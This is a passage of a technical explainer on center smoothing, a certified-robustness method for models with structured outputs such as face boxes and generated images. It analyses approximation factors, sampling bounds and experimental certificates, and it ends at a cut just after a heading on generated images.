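Cavaleiro and Alizadeh bound the minimum radius from below by half of the k(k−1)/2-th smallest pairwise distance. Dividing a ball's radius by this bound gives an upper limit on its approximation factor for that sample, but the limit can be loose.

For the sample −1, −1, 1, 1, 100, 200, 300, 400 with k = 4, the sixth smallest distance is 2, so the bound is 1. This equals the smallest radius, and the ratio correctly shows that the factor-two rule may have doubled it. For the sample 12, 14, 17, 19, 31, 33, 36, 40, the sixth smallest distance is 4, so the bound is 2. The sample-centred ball has radius 5, so the bound guarantees only a factor of 2.5, which is worse than the general guarantee of 2. The true factor is 1.43. The bound is low because it counts short distances from both groups, although no small ball contains points from both.

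The bound is also weak for high-dimensional vectors. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 coordinates, a quarter of all pairwise distances are below about 77.7, so the bound is half that, or 38.9. The best sample-centred ball has radius 76.5, so the bound shows only that its factor is at most 1.97, although the true factor is about 1.38.

In Euclidean space, the averaging step from the hardness proof gives another lower bound on the radius. If k points lie in a ball of radius r, the squared distances between all pairs of them add up to at most k²r². The sum of the k(k−1)/2 smallest squared distances in the sample, divided by k², is therefore a lower bound on r². In the Gaussian example, this raises the bound on r from 38.9 to about 54.5 and lowers the limit on the factor to 1.40. For the eight numbers, this bound is only 1.7, so it is worth computing both bounds and using the larger.

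One way Cavaleiro and Alizadeh start their search is to pick a random point and compute the smallest ball containing it and its k−1 nearest neighbours. Starting instead from the point chosen by the factor-two rule, the same step can improve the rule's ball. The four numbers nearest to 14, counting 14 itself, are 12, 14, 17 and 19, and their smallest ball has centre 15.5 and radius 3.5, which is optimal. Starting from 36, the step gives a radius of 4.5, still better than 5. In the Gaussian example, just averaging the 5,000 outputs nearest to the chosen one moves the centre close to the true mean and reduces the radius from 76.5 to about 55.4.

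If the program keeps the new centre only when the radius shrinks, the worst-case factor remains at most 2. The formal β does not improve, because it has to hold at every perturbed input. The certificate can still become smaller, because it depends on R, the radius measured around the clean output, and a better centre usually makes R smaller.

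## How does β enter the certified radius?

The approximation factor β enters the guarantee once, through the ball at the attacked input x′. It raises the certified output radius from 2R to (1+β)R, which is 3R for the factor-two rule. A poor ball at the clean input x can loosen the guarantee further by increasing R. Both effects are easiest to see if we know the output distributions at x and x′ exactly, with no sampling error.

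### Two balls that must overlap

Write c for the smoothed output at x, c′ for the smoothed output at x′, and r*(x′) for the radius of the smallest half-enclosing ball at x′. With exact balls, the overlap argument of Kumar and Goldstein gives a point y that lies both in this ball and in the ball of radius R around c, so

d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ R + r*(x′).

The ball around c also holds more than half of the outputs at x′, so r*(x′) ≤ R and the centre moves by at most 2R. This last step makes the bound usable, because nobody knows which x′ the attacker will choose and so nobody can measure r*(x′). (The main text of the paper refers to the outputs at x in this step, where it needs those at x′. The appendix by Kumar and Goldstein has it right.)

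With an approximate algorithm, only the ball at x′ changes. Its radius is at most βr*(x′), which is at most βR, so the total becomes R + βR = (1+β)R.

The certified radius is (1 + β)R rather than 2βR because the factor β applies to only one of the two balls. The certification procedure first fixes the centre c and then measures the radius around it that holds the required share of outputs. R is therefore the true radius for that centre, however the algorithm found c, and needs no correction. With β = 2, the certified radius is 3R instead of 4R.

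| β | Certified output radius | Largest R that guarantees boxes an overlap of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2R | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 2.1R | 0.095 |
| 1.5 | 2.5R | 0.080 |
| 2 | 3R | 0.067 |

For a given R, replacing the factor-two rule with an exact algorithm would reduce the certificate by a third, which is the largest reduction any replacement could give.

### An exact ball at x and a bad one at x′

β describes the ball at x′, so finding a good ball at x does not justify a smaller β. For example, suppose the base model returns a single number that depends on t, the noisy input's position along one direction, measured from x in standard deviations of the noise. The attacker may move the input by two standard deviations (ε1/σ = 2) and moves it to t = 2.

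| Model's answer | Range of t | Share at x | Share at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below −3.09 | 0.10% | 0.00002% |
| 1 | −3.09 to −0.03 | 48.70% | 2.12% |
| −1 | −0.03 to 2.02 | 49.03% | 48.68% |
| 3 or 2.99 | above 2.02 | 2.17% | 49.20% |

In the last row the model returns 3 and 2.99 equally often, depending on the noise in some other direction.

At x, neither 1 nor −1 accounts for half of the outputs, so a ball centred on either needs radius 2. A ball around 0 needs only radius 1, the smallest radius possible. The factor-two rule returns 0, so its approximation factor at x is exactly 1. The Gaussian bound requires a ball that holds Φ(2) = 97.72% of the outputs at x, and the ball of radius 1 around 0 holds 97.83%, so R = 1.

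At x′, this ball still holds 50.8% of the outputs, as the bound guarantees. But the answer 0 now occurs about once in 5.6 million noisy copies, so a sample of 10,000 almost never includes it, and the rule then cannot choose it. Balls around −1, 1 and 3 all need radius 2 to hold half of the outputs. A ball around 2.99 needs a radius of only 1.99, which is enough to reach the answers at 1. The rule therefore returns 2.99, which is 2.99R from the clean output.

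Replacing 2.99 with a number closer to 3 brings the movement as close to 3R as we like. The factor of three is therefore the best possible for this rule, even on the real line, and so also for metrics in general. With 10,000 samples at each input, the example gives this result in roughly 95% of runs.

Even an exact algorithm may move from 0 to 2 in this example, because at x′ there are two smallest balls, both of radius 1, with centres 0 and 2. The output then moves by 2R, so the bound for exact balls is also tight. For any β above 1, we can put the far answers at 1+2β instead of 3. An algorithm with factor β may then return 1+β, so the general bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the algorithm.

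The same reasoning applies to heuristics that usually find a good ball. If a heuristic comes within 5% of the optimum on 999 inputs out of 1,000, the attacker can look for the remaining one. Using a smaller β therefore requires a proof that covers every x′ the attacker can reach. Testing the heuristic on many perturbed inputs is not enough, because infinitely many others remain untested.

### What the clean outputs can prove about x′

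Such a proof sometimes exists for the factor-two rule. The rule failed in the example because the sample at x′ contained no points close to 0. If enough outputs lie close to c at the clean input, some must still lie close to c under attack.

Let s be the radius of the ball around c that holds 1% of the outputs at x. With ε1/σ = 0.5, the Gaussian bound guarantees that this ball holds at least 0.24% of the outputs at x′, so the probability that a sample of 10,000 misses all of them is below 10⁻¹⁰. A sampled output within s of c lies within R + s of everything in the ball of radius R around c. That larger ball holds more than half of the outputs, so the sampled output's median distance is at most R + s. The rule returns an output whose median distance is no larger, so the certificate is R + (R + s) = 2R + s instead of 3R.

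This refinement is a direct calculation, not a published theorem, and Kumar and Goldstein do not use it. If R is 0.06 and s is 0.01, it lowers the certificate from 0.18 to 0.13. The gain depends on how many outputs lie near the centre:

- With a stronger attack, s has to cover more of them. At ε1/σ = 2, about 14% of the outputs at x are needed to leave 0.1% at x′. In the example only 0.1% of the outputs are closer to 0 than 1, so s is 1 and the bound is still 3R.
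- For high-dimensional vectors, all distances from a sampled output are nearly equal. Then s is almost as large as R and there is little to gain.
- Smooth-HD tries only about 30 candidates, which would usually all miss so small a region.

### How a badly placed clean centre raises R

A poor choice of c makes the certificate larger but never wrong, because the procedure measures R around whatever centre it has. Comparing R with R* shows how much larger, where R* is the radius of the smallest ball, with any centre z, that holds the required share of the outputs at x (69.2% when ε1/σ = 0.5). Let r* be the radius of the smallest half-enclosing ball at x.

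The ball that the algorithm finds has centre c, a radius of at most βr*, and at least half of the outputs. The ball around z holds more than half, so the two have a point y in common. For any output w in the ball around z,

d(c, w) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, z) + d(z, w) ≤ βr* + R* + R*.

A ball of radius βr* + 2R* around c therefore holds the required share, which gives

R ≤ βr* + 2R*.

The term βr* bounds the distance from c to the overlap, and 2R* is the diameter of the better ball. The ball around z holds more than half of the outputs, so r* is at most R*, and R is therefore at most (2+β)R*. Multiplying by the direct factor, 1+β, gives a certificate of at most (1+β)(2+β)R*, which is 6R* for an exact algorithm (β = 1) and 12R* for the factor-two rule (β = 2).

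Both values can occur. Suppose ε1/σ = 0.5 and the model returns −1 on 30.5% of noisy copies, 1 on 20% and 3 on 49.5%. The interval from −1 to 1 contains 50.5% of the outputs and the interval from 1 to 3 contains 69.5%. Each interval has radius 1, so r* and R* are both 1, and an exact algorithm may return the centre of either interval.

| Algorithm | Centre returned | R | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
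| Exact | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Factor-two rule | 1 or 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Factor-two rule | −1 | 4 | 12 |

The exact algorithm can do badly here because it minimises the radius of a ball containing half of the outputs, while the certificate depends on the radius needed to contain 69.2% of them. The proof would fail if the algorithm minimised the 69.2% radius instead, because only a bare majority of the outputs at x′ is sure to remain within R of c, so R would no longer bound the smallest ball containing 69.2% of them.

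A safer remedy is to let the program choose among the half-enclosing balls it can prove to be within a factor β of the smallest, and take the one whose centre gives the smallest radius when covering 69.2%. The proof requires only that the ball be within the factor β at every input, so the certificate is still (1+β)R as long as the program applies the same procedure everywhere. In the example, an exact algorithm with this tie-break would return 2.

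For vectors, the indirect effect can be nearly as large as the direct one. In the earlier example of Gaussian outputs with 3,072 coordinates, a ball around the mean needs a radius of 55.8 to hold 69.2% of the outputs, while a ball around the best of 10,000 sampled outputs needs 76.9. The factor-two rule therefore certifies 3 × 76.9 = 231. Averaging the outputs nearest to the chosen one lowers this to about 3 × 55.8 = 167, although β is still 2. An exact algorithm would certify about 2 × 55.8 = 112. The total reduction is a factor of 2.07, the product of 1.38 from the better clean centre and 1.5 from the smaller β. The first improvement seems easier to achieve because it requires only a better ball at x, not a new theorem.

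### Can another selection rule beat three?

Hsu and Sabato analysed the factor three some years before center smoothing, for their method of combining estimates. In their problem, more than half of a set of points lie within ε of an unknown target, and a rule has to return a point close to the target. Center smoothing has the same structure, where the points are the outputs at x′, the target is the clean output c, and ε is R.

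Their bound of 3ε for the point with the smallest median distance falls to 2ε if the rule may return any point in the space, not just one of the given points. The factors 3 and 2 are the values of 1+β for β = 2 and β = 1. Examples on the real line reach both bounds, but only through ties. For the factor of 3, they place two points at 2 and just under half of the points at each of 0 and 4. Every given point then has a median distance of 2, so the rule may return 4 when the target is at 1, a distance of 3 away.

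*Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data* (2019) applies the same argument to estimates that are sets of points. It compares them by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set. An algorithm in the paper searches for an estimate that has at least 4/7 of all the estimates within 2ε of it, and this estimate is within 3ε of the truth with high probability.

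In a general metric space, no rule that must return one of the given points can do better than choosing the point with the smallest median distance. The smallest case of Hsu and Sabato's proof uses the six corners of a hexagon, with distance measured in steps along the edges. A third of the points lie on each of three alternate corners. Each empty corner then has two-thirds of the points one step away and the remaining third on the opposite corner, three steps away. Whichever occupied corner the rule returns, the target may be the empty corner opposite, three steps away, because by symmetry the points give no way to distinguish the target from the other empty corners.

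The larger versions of this construction have n occupied and n empty corners, and each empty corner is one step from every occupied corner except its opposite. With n = 10, 90% of the points are within distance 1 of the target and the factor is still three. So in a general metric, requiring R to cover 90% of the outputs after the attack, instead of just over half, would not lower the factor. A similar construction shows that no rule can guarantee a factor below two in every metric space, even if it may return any point.

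These lower bounds apply to rules that use only the points. In center smoothing, an algorithm that used more information about how the outputs at x′ relate to those at x might not be subject to them, just as the bound of 2R + s is not when many outputs lie near the clean centre.

In Euclidean space, choosing the point with the smallest median distance still guarantees only a factor of three, because the worst case already occurs on the real line. But Hsu and Sabato's lower bound for any rule that returns one of the given points is only √3 (about 1.73) when slightly more than half of the points are near the target. They leave open whether any such rule can achieve a factor below three.

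If the rule may return any vector, a better one is known. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the others, and computing it is a convex problem. Hsu and Sabato credit Minsker with the result that if a share ½ + α of the points lie within ε of the target, the geometric median lies within

(½ + α)/√(2α) · ε

of it. This factor is 1.11 when 70% of the points are near the target, but 3.6 when only 51% are.

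We can apply the result to smoothing by returning the geometric median of the outputs instead of the centre of a ball. With ε1/σ = 0.5, a ball must hold 84.7% of the outputs at x to guarantee that it holds 70% at x′. In the Gaussian example, this takes a radius of 56.1 around the mean. Multiplying by 1.11 gives a certificate of about 62, compared with 112 for exact balls. The advantage disappears when a sizeable minority of the outputs are far away, because a ball that holds 84.7% may then have to include them. The result does not cover captions and pixel masks, which do not form a Euclidean space.

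### Squared distances: ten or nine?

Some popular distances violate the triangle inequality. LPIPS, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced, compares two images by passing both through a neural network. As *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes it, the method

1. normalises the activations at each pixel and layer to unit length,
2. multiplies each feature by a weight, fitted so that the distances agree with human judgements of similarity,
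3. squares the differences between the two images' weighted activations, and
4. averages the squares over the pixels of each layer and adds up the layers.

Because of the squaring, LPIPS satisfies only the relaxed triangle inequality, with γ = 2.

Kumar and Goldstein extend the certificate to any constant γ. With exact balls, the only change is in the step that uses the triangle inequality, and the bound becomes γ(R + R) = 2γR. With sample-centred balls, γ enters twice. The factor-two rule is now a factor-2γ rule, so the ball at x′ may have a radius of 2γR. Combining the two radii costs another factor γ:

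d(c, c′) ≤ γ(R + 2γR) = γ(1 + 2γ)R.

This is 3R for γ = 1 and 10R for γ = 2. Kumar and Goldstein use the factor of 10 to certify an image generator under LPIPS.

A short piece of algebra, which is not in their paper, reduces the ten to nine. The square root of LPIPS is an ordinary Euclidean distance between two long lists of weighted activations, so it satisfies the triangle inequality with γ = 1. Call this root distance ρ, so that d = ρ². A ball of radius R under d is a ball of radius √R under ρ. The guarantee for ordinary metrics says that the output moves by at most 3√R under ρ. Squaring gives

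d(c, c′) ≤ (3√R)² = 9R.

Changing the distance does not alter the smoothed model. Squaring preserves the order of distances, so the output with the smallest median distance and the set of outputs in each ball stay the same. A certificate computed with the factor ten can therefore be reduced by 10% without rerunning anything.

The general formula loses the extra R in its last step. For two root distances u and v, the triangle inequality bounds the squared distance by (u + v)², whereas the relaxed version allows 2(u² + v²). The second is larger by (u − v)². At x the root radius is √R and at x′ it may be 2√R, so the difference is exactly R. With exact balls the two radii have the same bound and nothing is lost:

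| Factor β under the root distance | Squared bound from the triangle inequality | Bound from the relaxed inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4R | 4R |
| 1.1 | 4.41R | 4.42R |
| 1.5 | 6.25R | 6.5R |
| 2 | 9R | 10R |

For squared distances, 9 is the smallest factor that works with this rule. In the example with answers −1, 0, 1, 2.99 and 3, the squared movement is 2.99², or about 8.94, and R is still 1.

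Nine and ten can't be compared directly with the three for ordinary metrics, because squaring also changes the scale of R. If the root radius is 0.2, R is 0.04, and the certificate of 0.36 corresponds to a root distance of 0.6, which is three times the root radius.

For any distance that is an increasing function of a metric, we can likewise convert R to the metric, multiply by 1+β, and convert back. *A generalized metric-type structure with some applications* (2022) gives the underlying inequality in general form and notes that it is sharper than the relaxed one.

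For the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the method gains more. Kumar and Goldstein note that it is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the normalised vectors, so it also has γ = 2 and a factor of ten. But the angle itself satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality. If R corresponds to an angle θ of at most 60 degrees, the angle between the two outputs is at most 3θ, and a trigonometric identity gives

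1 − cos 3θ = (3 − 2R)² R.

For R = 0.05 the certificate is 0.42, compared with 0.45 from the factor nine and 0.50 from the factor ten.

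## What does finite sampling add to the guarantee?

The bound (1+β)R assumes we know the output distributions exactly. With samples, we must replace R with an estimate R̂ that is large enough to be safe, the bound holds only with high probability, and the smoothed model may abstain. At Kumar and Goldstein's default of a million certification samples, sampling has little effect. With 10,000 samples and a strong attack, it can enlarge the certificate by as much as setting β = 2 does.

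Kumar and Goldstein use two procedures. Smooth computes the smoothed output and runs on every input, clean or attacked. Certify runs on the clean input and computes ε2. Each batch consists of the base model's outputs on fresh noisy copies:

| Batch | Default size | Purpose | Allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Smooth) | 10,000 | Find a small ball | 0.0025 |
| Check (Smooth) | 10,000 | Estimate how much the ball holds | 0.0025 |
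| Distance (Certify) | 1,000,000 | Compute R̂ | 0.005 |

### Smooth: find a ball, then check it

Smooth relies on Hoeffding's inequality. If an output lands in a given ball with probability μ, the share of n outputs that land there falls short of μ by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The same bound holds for the probability that the share exceeds μ by more than t.

Consider the smallest ball that holds a share ½ + Δ1 of the output distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least half of the search batch lands in it, except with probability e^(−2nΔ1²). The smallest ball around half of the batch is then no larger than this one, and the ball that Smooth finds is at most β times as large. Setting the failure probability to α1/2, with α1 = 0.005, gives

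Δ1 = √(ln(2/α1)/(2n)) ≈ 0.0173 for n = 10,000.

The ball must also hold enough of the distribution to overlap with the certified ball. Smooth draws the check batch and computes the share ρ of its outputs that land in the ball. The true share is at least ρ − Δ1, except with probability 0.0025. Smooth abstains if ρ − Δ1 is below ½ − Δ or if Δ1 exceeds Δ. At the default slack of Δ = 0.05, it abstains unless ρ ≥ 0.4673, which means at least 4,674 of the 10,000 fresh outputs must land in the ball.

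A ball that holds half of the distribution almost never fails this test, because the threshold is 6.5 standard deviations below one half. Smaller batches need more slack. With the 2,000 samples of the image-generator experiment, Δ1 is 0.0387, so a slack of 0.05 would put the threshold at 0.489, and Smooth would discard about one in six balls that hold exactly half. Kumar and Goldstein report Δ = 0.8 for this experiment, but Δ cannot exceed ½, so they probably mean 0.08.

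### Why the check needs fresh outputs

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a ball chosen before the outputs are drawn. Smooth chooses its ball because half of the search batch lies in it, so we cannot use that batch to estimate how much of the distribution the ball holds.

The difference can be extreme. Suppose again that the outputs lie one unit along separate axes, now with a trillion axes, all equally likely. The average of any 5,000 distinct outputs lies at distance √(1 − 1/5000) from each of them and √(1 + 1/5000) from every other output. An exact algorithm returns a ball with the smaller radius, which contains half of the search batch but only five billionths of the distribution. The check batch reveals this, so Smooth abstains. Enlarging the radius by 0.02% would bring in all the other outputs, so a slightly larger, approximate ball works better here than the exact one.

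For classifiers too, Cohen and colleagues use separate samples for selection and estimation. They guess the most common class from 100 noisy copies of the input and estimate its probability from 100,000 new ones.

### Certify: a high quantile of the distances

Certify starts from the centre that Smooth returned. A ball around this centre must still hold more than ½ + Δ of the outputs after an attack of size ε1. Inverting the Gaussian bound shows that it must hold a share

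p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε1/σ)

at the clean input. For ε1/σ = 2, p is 0.983, compared with 0.977 without slack.

Certify then computes the distances from the centre to m new outputs. It sets R̂ to their q-th quantile, the smallest distance that at least a share q of them do not exceed, where

q = p + √(ln(1/α2)/(2m)) and α2 = 0.005.

R̂ depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply to the ball of that radius. Kumar and Goldstein instead use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, under which the probability that the sample's share exceeds the true share by more than t at one or more radii is at most e^(−2mt²). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inequality gives a confidence band around the entire distribution function. The ball therefore holds at least a share p whatever value R̂ takes, except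 with probability 0.005.

| ε1/σ | p | q for m = 1,000,000 | q for m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| 2 | 0.9832 | 0.9849 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.9991 | 1.0007 | 1.015 |

At ε1/σ = 2, about 15,100 of a million sampled distances exceed R̂. With 10,000 samples, R̂ is the fifth-largest distance. At ε1/σ = 3, q exceeds one at both sample sizes, so certification fails. Bringing q below one would take about 3.4 million samples. Since q does not depend on the outputs, certification fails for every input, even if the model always returns the same box.

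With 10,000 samples and Δ = 0.05, the largest possible ratio ε1/σ is 2.01. The face-detector experiment uses these settings with a ratio of 2, just under the limit. The image-generator experiment also uses 10,000 certification samples, and if its slack is 0.08, a ratio of 2 would fail. Kumar and Goldstein test ratios of 1 and 1.5 in that experiment.

### What holds with 99% probability

Kumar and Goldstein state that, with probability at least 1 − α1 − α2 = 0.99, the smoothed output moves by at most (1+β)R̂ for all x′ within distance ε1. The wording suggests that one successful draw covers every x′. Their proof supports a slightly weaker statement, because it combines two random events:

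- At x, the ball of radius R̂ must really hold a share p of the outputs. If it does, the Gaussian bound applies to every x′ simultaneously, with no further sampling.
- At x′, Smooth must find a ball that is small enough and holds at least ½ − Δ of the outputs. Smooth draws new noise on each run, so this event is separate for each x′ and each query.

The guarantee therefore applies to any one x′ chosen without knowledge of the noise Smooth will draw there. The probability that Smooth's output at x′ is more than (1+β)R̂ away is at most 1%. A poor centre at x only enlarges R̂.

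An abstention does not count as a failure. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that, with high probability, their procedure for classifiers either abstains or returns the right class. The error rate among the outputs that Smooth returns could therefore be higher than the bound. If Smooth abstained on 90% of its runs at x′, the bound would allow 5% of the remaining outputs to be wrong.

The probability also applies to each certified input separately, so among 50 certified inputs, the bound allows a 22% chance that at least one R̂ is too small. A user also can't rerun Certify until R̂ looks good and keep the guarantee. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that a failed attempt has already used up the allowed failure probability. He proposes confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the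 user checks the growing sample. One version updates its interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and gives each successive update a smaller failure probability. Such a sequence could let Certify stop early or continue sampling, but the intervals would be slightly wider.

### Attackers who repeat queries or force abstention

Fresh noise gives an attacker a new chance with every query. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that if a classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. They tested this with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. As the number of attempts grew, the classifier with fresh noise became less accurate than one that reused the same noise, even with 100 noisy copies per prediction.

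Center smoothing's guarantee allows Smooth to fail at x′ with probability 0.005 per query, so the chance of at least one failure could be 50% after 139 queries. Repeated queries don't give the attacker more chances for R̂ to be wrong, because Certify computes it only once.

For the factor-two rule, 0.005 is far too pessimistic. If the centre is one of the sampled outputs, the other 9,999 are independent of it, so the DKW inequality applies to their distances from it. A ball around this centre that contains half of the search batch can hold less than 45% of the distribution only if the sample's share is wrong by almost 0.05, which has a probability of at most e^(−49.9). Multiplying by the 10,000 possible centres gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the chance that the ball is too large is smaller still. A trillion queries would produce a failure with a probability of at most about two in a million. With the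 5,000 samples of the face-detector experiment, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per query, so a million queries could produce a failure with a probability of up to 8%. These figures come from a direct calculation, not a published result.

Reusing the same noise removes the benefit of repeating a query, but an attacker who knows the noise can search for an x′ at which those particular copies mislead the model. The 99% guarantee does not cover an x′ chosen this way. Lucas and colleagues found that a standard attack on smoothed classifiers did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise once each prediction used around five copies. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that other attacks would gain nothing from fixed noise.

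The certificate does not prevent an attacker from causing abstentions either. Abstaining passes the input to a fallback, such as a human operator. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) show in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that attackers can overload a system this way. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier abstain by bringing two classes close to a tie. A tie between two boxes is less of a problem for center smoothing, because some ball always contains half of the search batch. An exact algorithm could still abstain often if an attacker found an input whose outputs were as scattered as the vectors along a trillion axes.

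With the factor-two rule, Smooth need not abstain at the default settings. The calculation that gave 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ does not use the check batch, so Smooth could skip the check and always return its centre. This would also cut the model runs per prediction from 20,000 to 10,000.

### The cost of a high quantile compared with the cost of β

Suppose the base model returns the first coordinate of its input. Its outputs then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an attack with ε1 = 2σ can move the smoothed output by exactly 2σ. Ignoring small random shifts of the centre, we can compute the certificate for each way of choosing the radius:

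| How the radius is chosen | Radius | Certificate with β = 1 | Certificate with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, no slack | 2.28σ | 4.56σ | 6.83σ |
| Known distribution, Δ = 0.05 | 2.39σ | 4.78σ | 7.18σ |
| 1,000,000 samples, DKW | 2.43σ | 4.86σ | 7.29σ |
| 10,000 samples, DKW | 3.49σ | 6.97σ | 10.46σ |
| 10,000 samples, binomial bound | 2.47σ | 4.94σ | 7.41σ |

With a million samples, slack and sampling error together enlarge the certificate by 7%. With 10,000 samples they enlarge it by 53%, slightly more than the 50% that β = 2 adds. The strength of the attack matters more than either. A radius of 0.67σ would hold half of the outputs, but holding 97.7% takes a radius of 2.28σ, 3.4 times as large.

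The number of samples also affects the best choice of σ. Kumar and Goldstein observe that, for a given ε1, a higher ratio ε1/σ gives smaller certificates because there is less noise. In this example, with β = 2 and a million samples, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the certificate from 4.56ε1 to 3.64ε1. With 10,000 samples, the same change raises it from 4.74ε1 to 5.23ε1, because the quantile is so extreme.

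Most of this loss is avoidable. The DKW margin is the same for every p, although a sample estimates shares near one much more accurately than shares near one half. At p = 0.983 and m = 10,000, the margin of 0.0163 is almost 13 standard deviations. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) proves a local version that accounts for this difference in accuracy and reduces the margin here to about 0.004.

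Certify needs only one quantile, and p is known in advance, so it does not need a bound that covers all radii. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which both center smoothing authors co-wrote, uses an exact binomial formula for this case. Of 10,000 distances, we expect about 168 to exceed the true p-th quantile, and the chance that fewer than about 135 do is 0.5%. Certify can therefore use roughly the 135th-largest distance instead of the fifth-largest, with the same guarantee. At ε1/σ = 3, the DKW bound needs 3.4 million samples, while the exact formula needs no more than 10,000 and uses the second-largest distance.

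The choice of bound can decide whether a certificate is useful. Suppose a face detector finds no face on 1% of noisy copies, which puts those outputs at the maximum Jaccard distance of 1. About 100 of 10,000 samples will be misses. At ε1/σ = 2, the DKW bound allows only four outputs beyond R̂, so R̂ is 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing, whatever the value of β. The binomial bound allows about 134, which is enough to exclude all the misses in nearly every run.

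## How large are the certificates in experiments?

On at least half of the test photographs, center smoothing guarantees that an attack of length up to 0.5 on a face detector leaves the new box overlapping the old one by at least 80%. Kumar and Goldstein state a value in words only for this certificate and present their other results as curves.

In every experiment, Kumar and Goldstein take fifty random test inputs for each setting, run Smooth and Certify on each input, and plot the median certified output radius ε2 and the median smoothing error against the attack size ε1. The noise σ grows in proportion to ε1, so ε1/σ stays fixed along each curve. Every run uses sample-centred balls, with β = 2 for ordinary metrics.

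| Base model | Distance | Search batch | Distance batch | ε1 | ε1/σ | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN face detector | Jaccard | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 3R̂ |
| BigGAN image generator | LPIPS | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 and 1.5 | 10R̂ |
| Autoencoders and image reconstruction | Total variation, angular | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.5 and 2 | 3R̂ |

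A fourth set of runs certifies the autoencoders and reconstruction models under Euclidean distance, with ε1/σ = 2.

The plots show no spread around the medians, so we can't tell from them how many inputs get an empty certificate. The median is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from only fifty inputs. With about 97% confidence, the median over all possible test inputs lies between the 18th and 33rd smallest of the fifty values.

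Certifying one input takes one to three minutes on a single RTX 2080 Ti gaming graphics card. For the face detector, this time includes 20,000 runs of the model, half of them in Smooth. Smooth also runs for every later prediction, so computing a single smoothed box may take half a minute or more, which is too slow for video.

### Face detection

One experiment runs MTCNN, a ready-made face detector, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At ε1/σ = 2, the median ε2 stays below 0.2 for every ε1 up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 could change 10,000 of them by 1.3 brightness levels each. An ε2 of 0.2 corresponds to an overlap of 80%, so a square box with sides of 100 pixels can shift sideways by at most 11 pixels.

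The certificate is three times R̂, so R̂ must be below 0.067 for at least half of the photographs. With 10,000 distances and the default slack, R̂ is the fifth-largest distance, so at most four of the 10,000 noisy copies of such a photograph can have produced a box further than 0.067 from the centre. For the 100-pixel box, that distance is a sideways shift of about 3.4 pixels. Kumar and Goldstein count a missing box as zero overlap, so the detector can have missed the face in at most four of the copies. At ε1 = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 brightness levels. The detector is remarkably stable under this noise, given that they did not train it on noisy photographs, and a replication should check this stability first.

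If an exact algorithm replaced the factor-two rule and R̂ stayed the same, the bound would fall from 0.2 to 0.133. The guaranteed overlap would rise from 80% to about 87%, and the largest sideways shift of the 100-pixel box would fall from 11 pixels to 7.

R̂ might also shrink, because an exact algorithm can find a better centre at the clean input. Kumar and Goldstein did not measure this, since they never compared the factor-two rule with a better ball. The share of ε2 that comes from approximation is therefore only partly known. One third comes from the formula, and the rest depends on how well the sampled centres fit the outputs. The rest is probably small for boxes, because a box has only four coordinates and some of the 5,000 sampled boxes should lie near the best centre. It could be larger for images. In the earlier example of Gaussian outputs with 3,072 coordinates, an exact algorithm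 would have reduced the certificate by about half in total.

Measuring the effect would take little computation. One could save the outputs from a run, compute a better centre from the search batch, and measure the distances from the new centre to the same certification outputs. The face detector would be a natural place to start, because the exact ball for boxes can be computed in polynomial time. NP-hardness was therefore not the obstacle in that experiment, which had the clearest result. Kumar and Goldstein did not test captions, transcripts or pixel masks, for which even the ball around all the outputs is NP-hard to find.

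### Smoothing error

The smoothing error, d(f(x), f̄(x)), is the distance between the base model's output and the smoothed model's output on the same input, without an attack. Kumar and Goldstein found that it grows with ε1 but stays well below ε2 in every experiment. For most of the face photographs they show, the smoothed box covers the original one almost perfectly.

By the triangle inequality, the distance between the box from an attacked photograph and the base model's box on the clean one is at most ε2 plus the smoothing error. If ε2 is 0.20 and the smoothing error is 0.03, the two boxes are within 0.23 of each other. If the base model's box is itself 0.10 from the correct box, the attacked box is within 0.33 of the correct one. Kumar and Goldstein do not compare the smoothed outputs with correct answers, because they wanted to show that the method works for many kinds of output and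 paid less attention to how good the base models were.

A smoothing error smaller than ε2 is weak evidence for the method, because almost any model would have one. The radius R̂ is at most a third of ε2 and is large enough to cover nearly all the outputs on noisy copies. If the clean output is no more unusual than the noisy ones, it almost certainly lies within R̂ of the centre too. The absolute size of the smoothing error is more informative, and it is low for the face detector.

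The experiments also include no attacks, so the plots don't show how close a real attacker would come to ε2, the upper limit on how far the output can move. In the earlier example of a model that returns one coordinate of its input, the certificate was 7.29σ with a million samples, although no attack could move the smoothed output by more than 2σ.

### Generated images

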